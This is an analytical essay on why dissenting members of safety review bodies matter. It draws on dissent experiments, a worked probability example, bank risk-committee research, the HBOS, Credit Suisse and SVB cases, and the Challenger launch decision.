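Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the other three were scripted so that two of them agreed with the participant.

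The third person in each group either agreed with the other two or argued for high compensation. Some objectors appeared to believe their argument, and others had been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate, but both used exactly the same words. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

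The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind privately agreed with the majority and that another privately believed the assigned argument, but they did not know the third kind's opinion. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible. Only authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. An advocate known to believe the argument had no such effect, although the only difference from authentic dissent was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the part.

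Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a role-player as they would with a real opponent, because nobody can talk a role-player out of a role. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. They also measured thoughts and solutions that people wrote down individually, and the tasks had no right answer to check a group's decision against. Listing more solutions to a management problem is quite different from spotting an unsafe launch.

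Other research is more favorable to devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews by Schwenk (1990) and Katzenstein (1996) in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions, though perhaps only because they gave the discussion more structure. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action, in three-person groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. Escalation fell when group members had disagreed beforehand and the group also used a devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be most useful alongside a real dissenter, and less useful to a body that has just lost one.

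Nemeth makes a partial exception for more demanding exercises. She told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and answering questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She is judging only one firm, but the reasoning makes sense, because writers who spend several days on a case have to look for evidence.

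### When disagreement helps and when it does harm

All the evidence above comes from short experiments with strangers or fellow students. In *Minority dissent and team innovation*, De Dreu and West (2001) studied working teams and found that those with more minority dissent were more innovative, but only if their members took a large part in decisions.

The same may be true of review bodies. If the chair settles the matter with the sponsoring executive before the meeting, a dissenter has little to influence, and the body may perform no worse after that person leaves. An outside observer should not be reassured just because a known critic still has a seat. But the study measured innovation, which is a different outcome from stopping something dangerous. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also point out that it relied on people's own ratings of how much dissent there had been, a weakness it shares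 with the surveys of groupthink in working teams.

Disagreement also has drawbacks that a single laboratory session tends to hide. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite field research in which it led to longer discussions, weaker cohesion and conflict, and they warn that members may withdraw from the task or the group. The extra 11 minutes in their own experiment were worthwhile. But a standing committee meets every month, and members who are tired of an argument may start to settle matters outside meetings. The dissenter's vote then no longer comes with a discussion that prompts others to examine the facts.

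Removing the dissenter would end that friction and probably shorten the meetings. But in the pilot experiment, the groups that agreed from the start decided fastest and nearly always chose the wrong candidate.

### What the missing vote is worth

An invented example separates the value of the dissenter's vote from these other effects. Seven members review an unsafe launch, and two objections are enough to block it. The dissenter objects with probability 0.6 and each of the other six with probability 0.1. Suppose for now that no member's objection makes another's more or less likely.

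The body fails to block the launch if none of the six ordinary members objects, because the dissenter can supply only one objection. It also fails if exactly one of the six objects and the dissenter does not. If *d* is the dissenter's probability of objecting and *q* is that of each other member, then

P(block) = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ − (1 − *d*) × 6*q*(1 − *q*)⁵

Here (1 − *q*)⁶ is the chance that none of the six members other than the dissenter objects, and 6*q*(1 − *q*)⁵ is the chance that exactly one does. With the dissenter present, the chance of a block is 1 − 0.531 − 0.4 × 0.354, or about 33%. If another member with *q* = 0.1 takes the dissenter's place, the chance is 1 − 0.531 − 0.9 × 0.354, or about 15%. If the seat stays empty, it is about 11%.

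Replacing one member in seven therefore cuts the chance of a block by more than half. But the body was letting two-thirds of unsafe launches through even before the dissenter left, so bringing that person back would not make it safe. With two 0.6 members and five 0.1 members, the chance of a block would have been about 57%. Losing the first of the two 0.6 members lowers that chance by 24 percentage points, and losing the second lowers it by another 18, so an observer who waits for the last critic to leave will react after the larger drop has already happened.

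Real members do not decide independently, because they hear one another's objections, read the same briefing papers and may share the same blind spots. The effect of a departure depends heavily on which of these links their decisions.

| How the members' objections are related | Chance of a block with the dissenter | With an ordinary successor |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 33% | 15% |
| An objection from the dissenter's seat raises each colleague's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 | 49% | 18% |
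| Half of unsafe launches show a visible warning. Ordinary members object with probability 0.2 to those and never to the rest | 29% | 21% |
| The other six always vote the same way, and object together 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

The second row represents the ally effect. If colleagues take courage from the dissenter, the departure causes a loss of 31 points instead of 18, so a calculation that treats members as independent understates the loss. In the third row, the ordinary members depend on the same clue, so they tend to object together or not at all. The dissenter less often supplies the missing second objection, and the loss falls to about 8 points.

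In the extreme case in the last row, the dissenter makes no difference because the others either block the launch without help or leave the dissenter to object alone. Such a body loses nothing measurable when its dissenter leaves, but only because it was already weak. All these probabilities are invented, and nobody could estimate them precisely for a real committee. An auditor can usefully ask whether colleagues have ever objected along with the dissenter, and whether they did so before or after the dissenter spoke.

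### Who leaves, and which departures matter less

Departures from a safety review body are unlikely to be random. Suppose that every objection to an unsafe launch carries the same small chance that the objector will leave, whether from frustration, for a better offer elsewhere or because of a manager's displeasure. In the seven-member example, the dissenter objects with probability 0.6 and each of the other six with probability 0.1, so the dissenter objects as often as the other six combined (6 × 0.1 = 0.6). The next person to leave therefore has about a one in two chance of being the dissenter, compared with one in seven if departures were random.

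Fear of reprisal could tilt the odds further, and so could managers who choose which members to reappoint. The remaining members may also struggle to replace the dissenter. Asch found that people who started out independent seldom yielded later, and that those who started by yielding seldom became independent. He observed this over a single series of trials and left open whether people are equally consistent across different situations. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect a compliant member to start dissenting because the dissenter has left.

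It is hard to tell what a dissenter's departure has caused, because whatever drove the dissenter out may also harm reviews directly. For example, a leader who announces a preferred answer early may drive out the dissenter, but would reduce the number of facts the group hears even if the dissenter stayed. If reviews then get worse, both the leader and the dissenter's absence may be responsible. Appointing another determined critic under the same leader could lead to a second resignation and little improvement.

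Some departures do little harm. A member who objects without having read the file contributes no facts, though even this person may have helped as an ally, just as a badly mistaken partner helped the experimental subjects. The loss of a habitual objector, who opposes safe and unsafe launches alike, is harder to judge. Someone who always objected would turn a rule that requires two objections into a rule that requires one, which would stop more unsafe launches but also more safe ones. If ordinary members object to a safe launch with probability 0.02, the body wrongly blocks about 1% of safe launches when the seventh member is also ordinary, and about 7% when the seventh member objects to 60% of launches, whether safe or unsafe.

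Colleagues may also stop listening to a habitual objector, or rely on that person to object for them. Suppose an objection from the dissenter in the example lowers each colleague's probability of objecting from 0.1 to 0.02. The chance of blocking an unsafe launch is then about 11%, lower than the 15% with an ordinary successor. A director should check what became of a departing critic's objections before deciding that the critic was just a nuisance. If later tests or accidents confirmed some of them, the critic was telling safe launches from unsafe ones, and the problem was that colleagues had stopped listening.

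A body may also manage without its dissenter if it has a firm habit of criticism. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions in hidden-profile tasks. They think such norms might substitute for real disagreement, but leave the question to future research. The norms may work only when some member already disagrees.

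The simplest way to avoid the loss is to appoint an equally independent successor. In theory, a new member who also objects with probability 0.6 keeps the chance of a block at 33%, but the successor needs time to learn what the predecessor knew and to earn the trust of colleagues who might join an objection. The best evidence of independence is a record of dissenting in earlier jobs when everyone else agreed, such as a vote against a project or an inconvenient written objection. Expertise in the subject is a poor guide to independence because an expert may have spent a whole career agreeing with the people who now want the launch.

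## Whom the reviewers report to: evidence from bank risk committees

A successor with a record of dissent may still report to the person who wants the launch. Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether this matters. They have employed risk reviewers for decades, listed banks publish part of how they organise them, and bad decisions eventually show up as losses. The evidence gives fair support to having senior reviewers and an attentive board, but much weaker support to the popular rule that reviewers should report to the board instead of the chief executive, because the main study of that rule depends on 13 banks.

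### How a bank checks its own risks

Lenders and traders in a bank's business units take risks to earn money, and their managers are the first responsible for keeping those risks within limits. Risk officers in a separate department propose the limits, measure the exposures and challenge the business units. Internal auditors check afterwards whether both groups followed the rules. The board of directors has a risk committee that oversees the bank's risk policy and questions the executives about it.

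The chief risk officer (CRO) runs the risk department. Powers vary between banks, but a CRO can typically refuse a trade or loan that would break a limit, and take a dispute to the chief executive or the board. A CRO usually can't stop the bank from raising the limit, entering a new market or growing very fast. The CRO can usually only advise on these strategic decisions, where the largest risks often begin.

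Before the 2008 financial crisis, many risk managers had even less influence. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) reports that the vast majority of banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no say in strategy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, led to stricter rules. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*

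This double reporting line gives the CRO access to the board, but it doesn't settle who decides the CRO's future. Banking Exchange's *Board's role in risk management evolving* describes a review of risk committ
ees' charters, most of which gave the CRO this kind of reporting line. Only 43% of the American charters addressed the need to keep the risk department independent.

### Stronger risk departments and smaller losses

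Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Their index has six parts. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. The index does not measure whom the CRO reports to.

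The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The difference is modest, and it comes from ordinary years as well as the crisis.

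Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO or an equivalent, so the title alone could not explain why some banks came through better than others. Ellul and Yerramilli then tested which parts of the index mattered. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid CRO. When they compared each bank with itself over 1995 to 2010, neither feature alone was reliably linked to tail risk. An auditor can therefore treat the CRO's rank and the committee's activity as good signs, but can't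 say how much each contributes.

Aebi and colleagues tested the reporting line directly by comparing 2006 governance data on 372 American banks with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They could establish the reporting line for only 85 banks, most of them large. These banks lost 26% of their share value on average. The estimates below adjust for size, capital, lending and several other features.

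| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Banks out of 85 | Difference in share return over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| CRO reports to the board | 7 | 24 percentage points better |
| CRO reports to the chief executive | 6 | 28 points worse |
| CRO sits on the executive board | 31 | No reliable difference |
| Board has a risk committee | About 20 | 31 points worse, offset by about 5 points for each meeting a year |

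The differences between reporting lines are very large but also very uncertain. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference is between about 7 and 41 points for reporting to the board, and between almost nothing and 55 points for reporting to the chief executive. Each group has so few banks that one or two unusual ones could produce much of the result. The remaining 72 banks had some other arrangement or no CRO, so the study also compares quite different kinds of bank.

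If each meeting really was worth about 5 points, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee. Committees met about four times a year on average. This calculation relies heavily on a small sample, but it suggests checking how often a review body meets before being reassured that it exists.

Having reviewers report to the board also makes sense only if the board wants caution. In the full sample of 372 banks, those with more independent directors and more directors from the finance industry did worse in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks towards risks that shareholders liked at the time. If a reviewer takes an objection to such a board, the directors may be keener on the risk than the chief executive is.

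### Whether the structure causes the caution

A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and promote its risk officer, who would then look effective without having stopped anything. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, notes that the limited evidence suggests a risk department's strength comes from the bank's wider governance.

Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines. But a cautious culture could have caused both the reporting lines and the smaller losses, and they state that they had no valid way to correct for such a hidden cause.

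When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant culture, higher scores still went with lower tail risk. But a bank might become more cautious, for example after a frightening loss, and then both cut its exposures and strengthen its risk department. So they looked for something that would change a bank's score without otherwise changing its risk. They used the average increase in scores among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. Banks whose peers had strengthened their risk departments had higher scores themselves in later years, and those higher scores still went with lower tail risk.

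This test depends on the assumption that the peers' changes had no other connection with a bank's later risk, which is debatable because banks of similar size face similar regulators and markets. A further test, which used each bank's own history, had the same result. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude fairly cautiously that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole effect, and accept that both explanations probably apply.

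They also found that banks with bad losses in 1998 had weaker risk departments in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A bad loss apparently does not make a bank take its reviewers more seriously. A judge should therefore check whether a reviewer's powers changed after an accident, and give little weight to promises to learn from it.

The Dodd-Frank Act provided a better test of cause and effect, because it forced some banks to create structures they had not chosen. It required a risk committee at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and a CRO at those with more than $50 billion. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared changes in risk at banks that had to adopt these structures with changes at other banks. It also compared banks just above a threshold with banks just below it, which should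 be similar in most other ways. It found no evidence that either a committee or a CRO reduced risk.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that risk fell after the law passed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the new committees with this improvement, even though banks without them improved too. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary from Drexel LeBow, part of one of the researchers' universities, adds that banks paid more attention to risk after the law, but that the increase was unrelated to the two requirements.

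The finding is stronger for committees than for CROs. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not compare banks on either side of the $50 billion threshold, because too few had assets between $20 billion and $80 billion. But the committee comparison applies mainly to banks with about $10 billion in assets, which are far smaller and simpler than the banks whose failure can endanger an economy.

More recent work supports this. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found no fall in risk at banks legally required to set up a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially when the committee's members knew more about risk. The study also includes interviews with risk committee chairs (20, according to an earlier version from 2021), who described active monitoring rather than rubber-stamping but complained that tasks required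 by regulators got in the way. Chairs have a reason to think well of their own committees, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the figures on risk.

The contrast between voluntary and compulsory committees has two possible explanations. Committees may do nothing, and cautious banks may simply be more likely to set them up. Or committees may work only when a bank gives them expertise and information and listens to them, which a law cannot easily compel. The studies don't show which explanation is right, but under either one a judge should give little credit to a committee that a company set up only because a regulator or a scandal forced it to.

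None of the studies that used the Dodd-Frank Act isolated the effect of changing a reviewer's reporting line. The rule that reviewers should report to the board remains plausible, since it keeps the person under review from controlling the reviewer's future, but its statistical support still comes mostly from the 13 banks in the study by Aebi and colleagues.

### How often directors vote no

Sending an objection to the board helps only if directors are willing to act on it, and they seldom vote against management. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Their published study puts the rate at which boards disagreed with the chief executive at 2.5%, slightly below the 3.3% in their working paper. Individual directors rarely dissented either.

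Government ministers, not the chief executive, appointed these directors, and reappointment did not depend on how well the directors or the company had done. The directors still almost always agreed, so freedom from the chief executive's patronage does not by itself produce dissent. The chief executive also attended virtually every meeting, which may have discouraged some objections.

The same boards could be forceful in other ways. Four chief executives left during the period, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the board had clearly pushed out at least two of them, although public information didn't reveal this. They also found that larger boards were less often unanimous and less likely to approve the chief executive's proposals. They suggest that a chief executive finds it harder to win over a large board before the meeting. The minutes don't record private conversations, so directors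 may have stopped some proposals before anyone voted.

Individual directors' votes are rarely public, but China's stock market regulator has required companies to publish them since 2004. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected all 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway.

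Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, which rules out that dissenters sat on worse boards. Independent directors in China can serve at most two terms, and management or a large shareholder often nominates them. In these split votes, the average likelihood of dissent was 34%, and directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second. Experience in the industry did not explain the difference, so the wish for reappointment probably does. Directors who had social ties to the company's leaders or ran other companies also dissented less, while lawyers dissented most.

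| What happened to independent directors | Dissenters | Colleagues who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Won reappointment | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the end of the term | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Some of those who left early may have wanted to go. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang found that dissent over financial reporting in Chinese companies often came before a resignation. Yang also found that resignations rose after a law sharply raised the penalties for directors who failed to detect misreporting, particularly at companies where misreporting was more likely. Making reviewers personally liable can therefore lead them to leave the companies that most need them.

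Dissent also brought rewards. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than their colleagues did, and the gain went mainly to directors who were not yet well known. When regulators punished a company, its dissenting directors were less likely to be penalized (about 31% instead of 44%). But another study of Chinese companies, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, found no long-run reward for vigilant directors and suggested that companies may prefer lax ones. It examined directors' formal opinions rather than votes, so both results may be right, but a director can't count on being rewarded for dissent.

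Although the disputed proposals usually passed, the objections had consequences because outsiders heard about them. Share prices fell by around 2% to 2.6%, the companies received fewer bank loans afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. A safety review body might have more influence if its recorded objections automatically reached a regulator or the full board, even if management could still override them.

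### HBOS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001, needed a government rescue in the financial crisis. Its chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, in 2004. In 2009 Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had lost his job because he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. He said his successor came from sales and had no experience of managing risk.

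HBOS had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations, and KPMG did not uphold them. Crosby also denied that Moore was dismissed because of the warnings. But KPMG was the bank's auditor, so it was judging a complaint about a paying client. Its finding is a reason not to treat Moore's account as established, but the same finding from a firm with no stake in the bank would be stronger evidence.

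The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards could judge the risk department without settling that dispute. In its 2013 report on HBOS, *An accident waiting to happen*, it found that the department had low status compared with the business divisions. Successive directors of group risk lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. A reviewer in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the divisions under review, whatever the organisation chart shows. The losses that brought HBOS down came mainly from corporate lending, whereas Moore's job was regulatory compliance, so keeping him might not have saved the bank.

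Credit Suisse had the right departments and still lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed in March 2021. A report that the bank's board commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss, published that July, described two groups of reviewers, one inside the business that served Archegos and the other in the separate credit risk department. Both knew that Archegos had broken its limits. On one measure, the bank's potential exposure in 2020 was over $500 million, against a limit of $20 million.

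Nobody at the bank with the power to stop its business with Archegos made the firm cut its positions or put up enough money to cover them. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. That month, while still waiting for Archegos to accept stricter terms, the bank paid the firm $2.4 billion that it could have tried to keep as protection. The most senior executives did not learn how serious the problem was until the week of the collapse. The credit risk department's formal independence achieved little because its staff did not escalate the matter in time. The bank had earned only about $17.5 million from Archegos in 2020, so reviewers may give way even over a client who brings in very little.

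For roughly eight months, from April 2022 until around the end of the year, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer to report to. The bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that the directors had not received adequate information about the bank's risks and had not held managers accountable for them. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the exposure.

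The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. The bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had a CRO, and had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. The vacancy is better seen as a symptom of how little need the bank's leaders felt for a risk officer. The bank also had a risk committee throughout. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) notes that Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed the same spring, also had one, and reports a theory that other directors stop watching a risk once a committee exists to watch it. Nobody seems to have tested that theory on banks, but a judge can check whether directors outside a safety committee ever ask about its decisions.

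These three banks show that a reporting line can fail because a chief executive removes the reviewer, the reviewers don't use the line, or the post stays vacant. The banks came to public attention because they failed, so we can't tell from them how often similar arrangements work.

### Questions to ask about a reporting line

An organisation chart usually shows only whom a reviewer sends reports to. A judge needs to know who has power over the reviewer, and different people may hold different powers. This applies to a bank, a hospital or an AI company.

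| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | Minutes of the appointment and the reviewer's previous job | The executive who sponsors launches chose the reviewer, or launches continue while the post is vacant |
| Who sets the reviewer's pay and decides on promotion? | The bonus terms and the next jobs of former reviewers | The bonus depends on launching, or the only way up is through the business under review |
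| Who funds the work? | The budget, staff numbers and access to test results | The business under review can withhold people or data |
| Who can remove the reviewer? | The charter, recent departures and recent reorganisations | One executive can dismiss or reassign the reviewer, or abolish the post, without a vote of the board |
| Who hears an appeal? | Records of past appeals and how long they took | Nobody has ever appealed, or the launch goes ahead before the appeal is heard |

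The rules on removing reviewers matter especially, because the Chinese votes suggest that even the hope of reappointment makes people object less. A single long, non-renewable term would take away that motive, though not the hope of a good job afterwards. The rules should also cover reassignment, since a chief executive who can't dismiss a reviewer can often reorganise the department instead.

A right of appeal is easy to write into a charter, so a judge should ask when somebody last used it and what happened. The judge should also ask whether the reviewer ever meets the board without the chief executive in the room. If the reviewer has to ask the chief executive for a place on the board's agenda, the person whose decision is under appeal controls whether the board hears about the appeal.

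## What happens to reviewers who object

A right of appeal is little use to reviewers who are afraid to use it or think it would change nothing. Reviewers form these expectations partly by watching what happens to colleagues who object. If a dissenter leaves after managers punish or ignore an objection, the remaining reviewers may become less willing to object.

### Fear and futility

In the theoretical paper *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that staff fall silent when they come to share the beliefs that speaking up about problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of getting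 a bad reputation, for instance as a troublemaker. Others thought that speaking up would do no good. The sample is too small to show how common silence is, but it suggests that people can stay quiet even when they don't expect to be fired.

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) is the best-known study of what happens when people feel safe speaking up. She surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company, with questions such as whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek criticism, and people outside the teams rated their work more highly.

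Edmondson's earlier study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), found that among eight hospital units, those with more open leaders had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She attributed this to nurses in these units being more willing to report errors, not to their making more of them. Likewise, a review body with many recorded objections may be healthier than one with none.

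James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain for *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing so. The link was strongest among the best performers, so a manager who seems closed to ideas may lose the most useful criticism first.

However, employees may stay silent even under a good manager. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson described unspoken rules that employees bring to a job, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, going over the boss's head, or raising a problem without solid data. People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, whatever their current boss was like. Reviewers may therefore take a long time to start voicing dissent, even under a new chair who welcomes it.

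In *Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis of 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, Frazier and colleagues (2017) found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and better performance. Another meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), found that speaking up and staying silent are not simple opposites, since someone may raise many concerns and still hold back the most awkward one. Silence was more closely related to a lack of psychological safety, while speaking up was more closely related to believing that one could make a difference.

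If that is right, a rule against retaliation can remove one reason for silence and still produce few objections, because members also need to see that objecting sometimes changes a decision. Most of this research relies on surveys about everyday suggestions and concerns, though, and speaking up successfully may itself make people feel safe. None of these studies followed a safety committee after it lost its dissenter, so the best evidence on that comes from individual cases.

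### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Cold made the rubber stiff and slower to seal. In the coldest launch until then, at 53°F, gas had leaked past the first ring in a joint and left a long arc of black soot. The forecast for that night was as low as 18°F.

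The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the telephone conference between Thiokol and NASA on the evening before the launch. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected that gas had also got past an O-ring in a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that the damage had been much worse in the cold, but he could not quantify the danger.

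George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that Thiokol's recommendation against launching appalled him, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore block the launch as long as it kept to that recommendation.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly recalls the general manager, Jerry Mason, opening by saying they had to make a management decision. Another engineer, Arnie Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers and stopped when he saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, received what he calls cold stares, and gave up because further argument seemed "fruitless". Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.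 Only the four senior executives voted, and all four chose to launch.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who had opposed the launch, told NPR in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he wished he had said there was a dissenting view. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

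The Presidential Commission found that the four top officials responsible for the launch had never heard of Thiokol's objection. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew that some people at Thiokol were worried, but his staff told him they had resolved the matter. He testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all the engineers were against the launch. Officials have an obvious reason to say this after a disaster, but they could not have weighed an objection that nobody passed on.

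Thiokol's managers had commercial reasons to give way. According to Michigan Public, their contract with NASA was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. Lund gave the commission a different explanation, saying that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove the boosters would fail, and he couldn't. A review body can lose its power to block in this way, even with the same members and charter, if its chair starts asking objectors for proof.

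The engineers' silence fits the research on futility better than that on fear. Boisjoly had spoken bluntly to his superiors and stopped because he thought they had made up their minds. The silence is also consistent with the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson described, since the engineers lacked conclusive data and would have had to contradict their managers in front of a customer.

### What became of the engineers

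Thiokol treated the objectors much more harshly after they spoke to outsiders. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had also argued for a delay that night. At a closed hearing in February, he interrupted a NASA official's testimony to tell the commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Boisjoly later gave the commission his memos, including one from six months before the accident that warned of a catastrophe.

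By May both men had jobs that kept them away from NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that the company denied intending to punish them, and that more than 30 senators had protested. The company's chairman had told the Wall Street Journal that people were paid to work, not to "wander around the country gossiping".

Congress had unusual leverage over Thiokol because the company depended on NASA contracts. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution threatening to bar the company from future contracts if it punished its engineers. According to LAist's *Remembering Allan McDonald*, the company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

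Boisjoly's account in *Post-Disaster Treatment* is less happy. He says that McDonald only got his old job back, that some people who had kept quiet were promoted, and that colleagues turned on the witnesses because they thought the testimony was hurting the company. Boisjoly went on sick leave that July and never returned. He wrote this within about three years of the accident and had left on bad terms, so his account of other people's careers deserves some caution.

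But his version may have mattered more than the official one to the colleagues who remained. An employee deciding whether to object would have seen one witness recover his career with the help of Congress and another leave on disability pay. Few objectors can expect 30 senators to write on their behalf. When a judge asks what became of a reviewer who objected, the answer should therefore cover the reviewer's job title, duties and standing with colleagues over at least the next year or two.

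### Groupthink or normal practice

Several researchers have treated the Challenger decision as a case of groupthink. In *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) searched the commission's report for statements showing that an element of Janis's model was present or absent. They found 88, about two-thirds of which showed that an element was present. That proportion rose during the last 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high.

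Counting statements is more transparent than a simple narrative, but Esser and Lindoerfer did not code a launch that went well, so a ratio of two to one might be typical of any tense decision at NASA. They also found no statements about several elements. Two later readings of the same report disagree. Esser recounts that one team found all eight symptoms, while his own 1995 study found only five, with no illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotyping of opponents.

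The report was a selective source. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the telephone conference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, according to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, spent about a decade on the case, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews. She initially expected to find that managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

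Vaughan abandoned that idea when she found that they had mostly followed the rules. For example, the commission was angry that a NASA manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters. But she learned that a launch constraint at NASA called for an extra review and did not forbid a flight, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each time the next flight came back safely, the same or slightly worse damage became easier to accept. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had themselves prepared the analyses that justified earlier ones.

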